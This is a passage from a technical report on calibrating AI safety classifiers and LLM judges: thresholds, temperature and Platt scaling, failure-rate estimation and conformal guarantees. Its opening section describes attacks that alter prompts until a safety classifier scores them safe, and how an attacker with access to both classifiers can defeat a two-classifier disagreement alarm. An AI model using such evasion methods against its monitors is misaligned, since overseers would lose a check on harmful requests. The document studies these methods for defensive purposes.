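That result suggests comparing two classifiers directly. Leong used 49 prompts that an automated attack had altered until the DeBERTa classifier scored them as safe. The test flagged a prompt if the gap between DeBERTa's score and a second classifier's score was larger than the gap on 95% of clean inputs.

| Second classifier | Altered prompts flagged |
|---|---|
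| Llama Guard 3 | 37 of 49 (76%) |
| Text-Moderation, another small classifier | 46 of 49 (94%) |
| Either of the two | 48 of 49 (98%) |

Random text of the same length triggered the Llama Guard alarm on only 6 of 49 prompts, so the alarm was not just reacting to strange text. Using two extra classifiers adds their false alarms, and Leong did not adjust the thresholds to compensate.

A general language model can serve as the second classifier. In this test, the alarm went off when GPT-4o mini gave a prompt a score of at least 0.5 and DeBERTa gave it a lower one. This rule flagged 84% of the 49 prompts, with false alarms on 0.7% of 1,000 harmless ones.

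Disagreement between two classifiers reveals an attack only if the attack fools just one of them. On 50 prompts that both models already judged harmful, the disagreement alarm went off once. That is acceptable if the first classifier blocks such prompts anyway, but the two would disagree just as rarely if both were fooled. When Leong simulated an attacker with full access to two closely related classifiers, both ended up scoring 11 of 20 prompts as safe, though some of those had scored as safe from the start. Of the 13 prompts that both classifiers had first judged unsafe, the attack succeeded on 6.

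An attacker without access to the second classifier did much worse. None of the 50 altered prompts that fooled DeBERTa fooled Llama Guard, although with so few prompts the true rate could be as high as 7%. *Turning Bias into Bugs* similarly found that attacks tailored to one AI judge did not easily transfer to others. Keeping the second model secret and choosing one with different weaknesses should therefore help. For AI judges, that may mean using models from different companies, since Apollo Research found that Claude models tended to make the same errors.

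The alarm also needs valid scores from both models. Some reasoning models reach a short output limit before they answer. With a limit of 16 tokens (short pieces of text), o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no valid scores in 100 attempts each, and the software recorded a default score instead. To return a valid score half the time, o3 needed about 46 tokens on simple harmless prompts but 117 on harmful prompts with added text. A developer who tests the limit only on harmless prompts could therefore set it too low for attacks. Missing scores should trigger a retry or a review and should never enter a cohort as if they were real.

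## How much do a few labels from the new context help?

Sixteen labelled answers from a new task usually improve an AI judge's probabilities, although labels from other tasks can help almost as much. Setting a threshold for a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1% takes at least 99 harmless items. Showing that a monitor rarely misses harmful requests can take tens of thousands of randomly sampled requests, because few are harmful.

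### Temperature and Platt scaling

A developer with some labelled items can fit a function that turns a judge's raw probabilities into better ones. Two common functions change a score's log-odds, logit(s) = log[s / (1 − s)], and then convert the result back to a probability with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant T:

new probability = σ(logit(s) / T).

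Platt scaling fits a slope and an offset:

new probability = σ(a × logit(s) + b).

A score of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94. With T = 2, temperature scaling halves this to 1.47, a probability of 0.81. Platt scaling with a = 0.5 and b = −1 gives 0.47, a probability of 0.62.

Temperature scaling moves scores toward or away from 0.5 but never across it, so it can correct a judge that is too confident but not one that is too harsh. Platt scaling can correct both problems. However, its offset also depends on the share of correct answers in the fitting data, and that share may be quite different in the next task.

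### Sixteen labels from a new task

Afrin and Shihab tested both methods on eight tasks: mathematics, coding, summarization and five kinds of question answering. A small language model answered 40 items per task. Each judge read the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, then scored the model's answer for correctness from 0 to 1.

The researchers ran 1,176 transfers. In each, they fitted a correction for one judge on 24 labelled items from one task and applied it to another task. The 448 primary transfers used eight judges with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, each on all 8 × 7 = 56 ordered pairs of tasks. Another 224 used four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 56 used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The remaining 448 repeated the primary transfers with answers from a second small model.

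For comparison, the researchers also fitted corrections on 16 labelled items from the new task. They tested every method on the task's other 24 items using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for an incorrect one). Lower is better. The table shows how often each correction gave a worse Brier score than the raw scores did.

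| Correction | Labels from the new task | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse | Made worse, second answer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, from one other task | 0 | −0.147 | 13% | 8% |
| Platt, from one other task | 0 | −0.052 | 34% | 24% |
| Temperature, from all seven other tasks | 0 | −0.163 | 17% | 9% |
| Platt, with reweighted old items | 0 | −0.052 | 34% | 23% |
| Platt, with label-shift correction | 0 | +0.023 | 49% | 59% |
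| Temperature, from the new task | 16 | −0.171 | 9% | 5% |
| Platt, from the new task | 16 | −0.136 | 12% | 11% |

Comparing the best result (9% of transfers made worse) with Platt scaling from another task (34%) overstates the value of the new labels, because the two results also use different methods. Temperature scaling from one other task made only 13% of transfers worse, and pooling seven tasks gave nearly the same average improvement as the 16 new labels. The labels mattered more for Platt scaling, where they cut the share made worse from 34% to 12%. A correction fitted on the new task stays the same whichever old task it is compared with, so the 9% means that 6 of 64 combinations of judge and task got worse (95% confidence interval 0% to 24%).

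The raw probabilities were also very poor. Their average Brier score was 0.414, worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 0.5. Using the 16 labels lowered the average to about 0.243, so a large part of the gain may have come from making overconfident judges less confident.

New labels may matter more for better judges, because a bad correction can make their probabilities less accurate. For the four larger open judges, Platt scaling from another task made 55% of transfers worse, while Platt scaling with 16 new labels lowered the average Brier score from 0.299 to about 0.18. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, scaling from another task raised the Brier score by 0.052, while scaling with new labels lowered it by 0.052 and made no transfers worse. The Claude result covers only one strong judge and 320 answers.

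Reweighting old items to resemble the new task made no difference. The two tasks' questions had so little in common that nearly all the weights came out equal, as they did for most of the safety classifiers that Leong tested. Reweighting did work in a simulation with overlapping data, lowering the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256. The label-shift correction worked when only the share of correct answers changed, but when the task really changes, other things evidently change too.

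Recalibration improved the probabilities but not the decisions based on them. In one test, the system accepted an answer if its probability was at least 0.5 and otherwise abstained, and each abstention carried a fixed penalty. Platt scaling fitted on the other seven tasks raised the average penalty from 0.507 to 0.728, because it pushed many scores below 0.5 and cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37%. Temperature scaling cannot change these decisions, since it never moves a score across 0.5. A developer who recalibrates a judge should therefore check the threshold separately.

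The study used mostly small judges, two small answer models and only 40 English items per task. The correctness labels for two tasks came from rough automatic rules. Still, in each of ten random splits of the items, temperature scaling with 16 labels from the new context was best or tied for best, and it made at most 16% of the primary transfers worse.

### How many labels each job needs

Fitting a temperature uses every labelled item to estimate one number. A threshold for a low FPR depends only on the few harmless items with the highest scores, so it takes more data. If the true FPR is f, the standard error of an estimate from n harmless items is

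√[f(1 − f) / n].

At a true FPR of 1%, the standard error of the measured FPR is about 1 percentage point with 100 items and 0.3 points with 1,000. With 100 items, there is a 37% chance that none exceeds the threshold, in which case the developer would measure an FPR of 0%.

A developer can also use the highest score among n harmless items as the threshold. A new harmless item from the same source is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 items, so it exceeds the threshold with probability 1/(n + 1). This is 5.9% with 16 items and 1% with 99. *ConfGuard* (2026) tests a monitor for AI agents that maintain machines, calibrated with data from only 50 engines. At a 1% target, the monitor never intervened.

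The 1% is an average over possible samples, and any one sample of 99 items has a 14% chance of giving a true FPR above 2%. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes a stricter method that keeps the error rate below a limit with high probability. For 95% confidence in a limit of f, the number of items n must be large enough that (1 − f)^n is at most 0.05.

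| Target FPR | Harmless items needed for the target on average | Harmless items needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

Cohort normalization can estimate a 1% threshold from the mean and standard deviation of only 20 harmless scores, but it has to assume a shape for the score distribution. That assumption is risky for guard models, whose probabilities often cluster near 0 and 1.

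When misuse is rare, people can sort 1,000 recent requests by score and read down from the highest until they have found ten harmless ones, which might mean reading only a dozen requests. Setting the threshold at the tenth harmless score gives an FPR of about 1%, because nearly all the requests they did not read are harmless too.

Certifying that a monitor is safe also requires harmful requests. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of them, a developer must test it on at least 59, and it must catch them all. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful, a random sample would need about 59,000 requests to include 59 harmful ones. Developers can write harmful prompts instead, but the result may not hold for real misuse.

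Afrin and Shihab also tried to use labels to certify that a correction had failed in a new task. With 16 labels, their test never rejected a correction. With 1,024 labels in a simulation, it detected only 13% of corrections whose calibration error exceeded a limit of 0.10. They conclude that a developer with few labels should use them to fit a new correction.

### Estimating failure rates with an imperfect judge

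Sometimes a developer only needs to know what share of a chatbot's answers fail in each language. If the true failure rate is θ, a judge flags

share flagged = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × FPR,

where the true-positive rate (TPR) and FPR now refer to failed and acceptable answers. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which comes from disease screening and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for AI judges:

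θ = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If a judge with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% flags 17% of answers, the estimated failure rate is 0.07/0.70 = 10%.

The developer has to estimate the TPR and FPR from human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in these estimates. With about 200 labels and a judge that recognizes 90% of correct and 70% of incorrect answers, the interval is about 0.18 wide at an accuracy of 50%. Using the same labels directly, without the judge, would give a width of about 0.14. One of the paper's examples has an interval narrower than 0.1 with the same judge and number of labels, but the estimated accuracy there is 0, so the interval is cut off. In the paper's test on a benchmark of human preferences between chatbots, none of the seven judges was accurate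 enough for the correction to beat human labels alone.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the data differently:

estimate = judge's average on all items + average of (human label − judge's label) on the labelled items.

When a developer reuses labels from an old context, PPI assumes that the gap between the true failure rate and the judge's flag rate stays the same, while Rogan–Gladen assumes that the judge's TPR and FPR stay the same. Suppose 50% of answers failed in the old context and 10% fail in the new one, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% in both. The judge flagged 45% of answers in the old context, so PPI adds 5 percentage points. The judge flags 17% in the new context, so PPI estimates a 22% failure rate, while Rogan–Gladen correctly estimates 10%. But if the FPR rises to 20% in the new context, the judge flags 26%. Rogan–Gladen then estimates 23% and PPI estimates 31%,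 although the true rate is still 10%.

Comparisons between two chatbots can fail in the same way if the judge makes different errors on each. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used Mistral Large as the judge to compare the accuracy of two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on exam questions. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
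|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the judge's TPR and FPR differed by 38 points on Qwen's answers but by only 9 on Gemma's. The correction divides by this difference, so a small difference magnifies any error. With shared error rates, the correction got the direction wrong, and its 95% interval was entirely below zero, from −49 to −19 points. With separate rates, the interval ran from −64 to +53. PPI++, a version of PPI that gives less weight to an uninformative judge, got the direction right but overestimated the lead, and its interval excluded the true value. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the difference between TPR and FPR for each model before trusting any correction.

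Developers can also limit the error that comes from having few labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the judge's TPR and FPR to plausible ranges computed from the labels, which reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Estimating one set of rates for answers where the judge was more confident and another for answers where it was less confident reduced the error by up to about 30%. A developer could also estimate separate rates for each language, but would need labels in every language.

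Certifying that a failure rate is below a limit takes a statistical test as well as an estimate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a test that allows for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. Suppose the limit is 25%, the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, and the developer has 10,000 judge verdicts and 100 human labels, 25 of which are failures. To certify with 95% confidence, the estimated failure rate must be below about 19%. With the 100 human labels alone, it would have to be below about 18%, so the 10,000 verdicts add little. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, an estimate below about 24% would be enough.

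Labels can also show when an old correction has stopped working. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) fits a correction once, then uses a few labels from each new context to test whether the average remaining error is zero. The correction held for three variants of a chatbot but was off by 0.31 for one designed to be unhelpful. An error that large is easy to detect. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 16 has a standard error of 0.075, so 0.31 is more than four standard errors from zero. An average error of 0.05 would take about 144 labels to reach two standard errors. The reference labels came from GPT-5, so the study does not show that the corrected scores match human judgments.

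### What conformal thresholds guarantee

Conformal methods choose a threshold from labelled data so that an error rate stays below a target, whatever the distribution of scores. The ranking argument for harmless items is a simple example, and it holds only if new items are exchangeable with the labelled ones.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, apply this to medical summaries. A judge scores how well the source supports each sentence, and the system flags sentences at or below a threshold. With n labelled documents, the system chooses the lowest threshold for which

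n/(n + 1) × (share of documents with an unflagged false sentence) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ target.

With 100 documents and a target of 15%, at most 14 of them may contain an unflagged false sentence. On five collections, 6% to 13% of new documents contained one, and the system flagged 8% to 24% of sentences. But the researchers split each collection at random, which made the documents exchangeable. The guarantee also holds only on average, so a particular group of patients could have a higher error rate. Bedi and colleagues recommend recalibrating with local examples in each new setting.

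In *CS-WCP*, Shihab and Afrin (2026), who also tested temperature scaling, measured what happens when the task changes. Their system outputs "correct", "incorrect" or both, and aims to include the true label 90% of the time. With thresholds from the old task, the output included the true label 88.2% of the time on average across 336 task changes, but missed the target in 128 of them.

Allowing for uncertainty about the new mix of questions raised the average to 96.2% and reduced the misses to 48. However, the system then gave an average of 1.87 labels per answer, so it usually gave both labels and did not choose between them. A system that gave both labels 96.2% of the time and no label otherwise would reach the same average with 1.92 labels per answer. Tuning a related method with 60 labels from the new task reduced the misses to 11, but that method also gave 1.92 labels per answer.

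Online conformal methods keep adjusting the threshold as outcomes arrive. This can hold an error rate steady, but it can also hide a change, as an updated cohort can. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tested one such method on a question-answering system that outputs sets of possible answers. With a fixed threshold, a shift roughly quadrupled the share of true answers missed. With the online method, that share stayed near its 10% target, so someone watching only that number would have seen little sign of the shift.

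### A comparison that could settle the matter

No published study appears to compare cohort normalization with these uses of labels on the same safety classifier. A suitable test could cover four languages and three domains, such as medicine, coding and general conversation. In each of the 12 contexts, people following one written policy would label 2,500 harmless and 400 harmful test requests. The standard error would then be 0.2 percentage points for an FPR of 1% and 2 points for a TPR of 80%. The requests should come from real users or native speakers, because translation would remove real differences between languages.

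Every method would get the same budget for labels and model calls, equal to the cost of 16, 100 or 1,000 labels per context. Checking that cohort members are harmless would count as labelling. Methods that need no labels could spend the money on more model calls.

| Method | Data from the new context | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | None | English threshold |
| Normalization with recent traffic | Unlabelled scores | One threshold for all contexts |
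| Normalization with a harmless cohort | Mean and spread of harmless scores | One threshold for all contexts |
| AS-norm | Harmless items most similar to each request | One threshold for all contexts |
| Threshold resetting | Highest harmless scores | Separate threshold for each context |
| Temperature or Platt scaling | Harmless and harmful items | One probability for all contexts |

The researchers would fix all thresholds before the test and report the FPR, TPR and Brier score for each context. They would then repeat the test with harmful requests making up 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the traffic, rebuilding the unlabelled cohorts each time. Finally, they would replace 1%, 5% and 20% of each harmless cohort with harmful requests, first chosen at random and then chosen to resemble the attacks in the test. The requests that resemble the attacks matter most for AS-norm, because it would select them.

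Normalizing a whole context with one mean and standard deviation is equivalent to giving it a separate threshold, so it can beat threshold resetting only by finding a better threshold from few items. Any such advantage should appear at 16 or 100 labels. With 1,000 labels, resetting should do at least as well, since it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. AS-norm can also change the ranking within a context, so it would have to catch more harmful requests at the same FPR to justify the extra computation. If neither advantage appears, resetting the threshold is the simpler choice.
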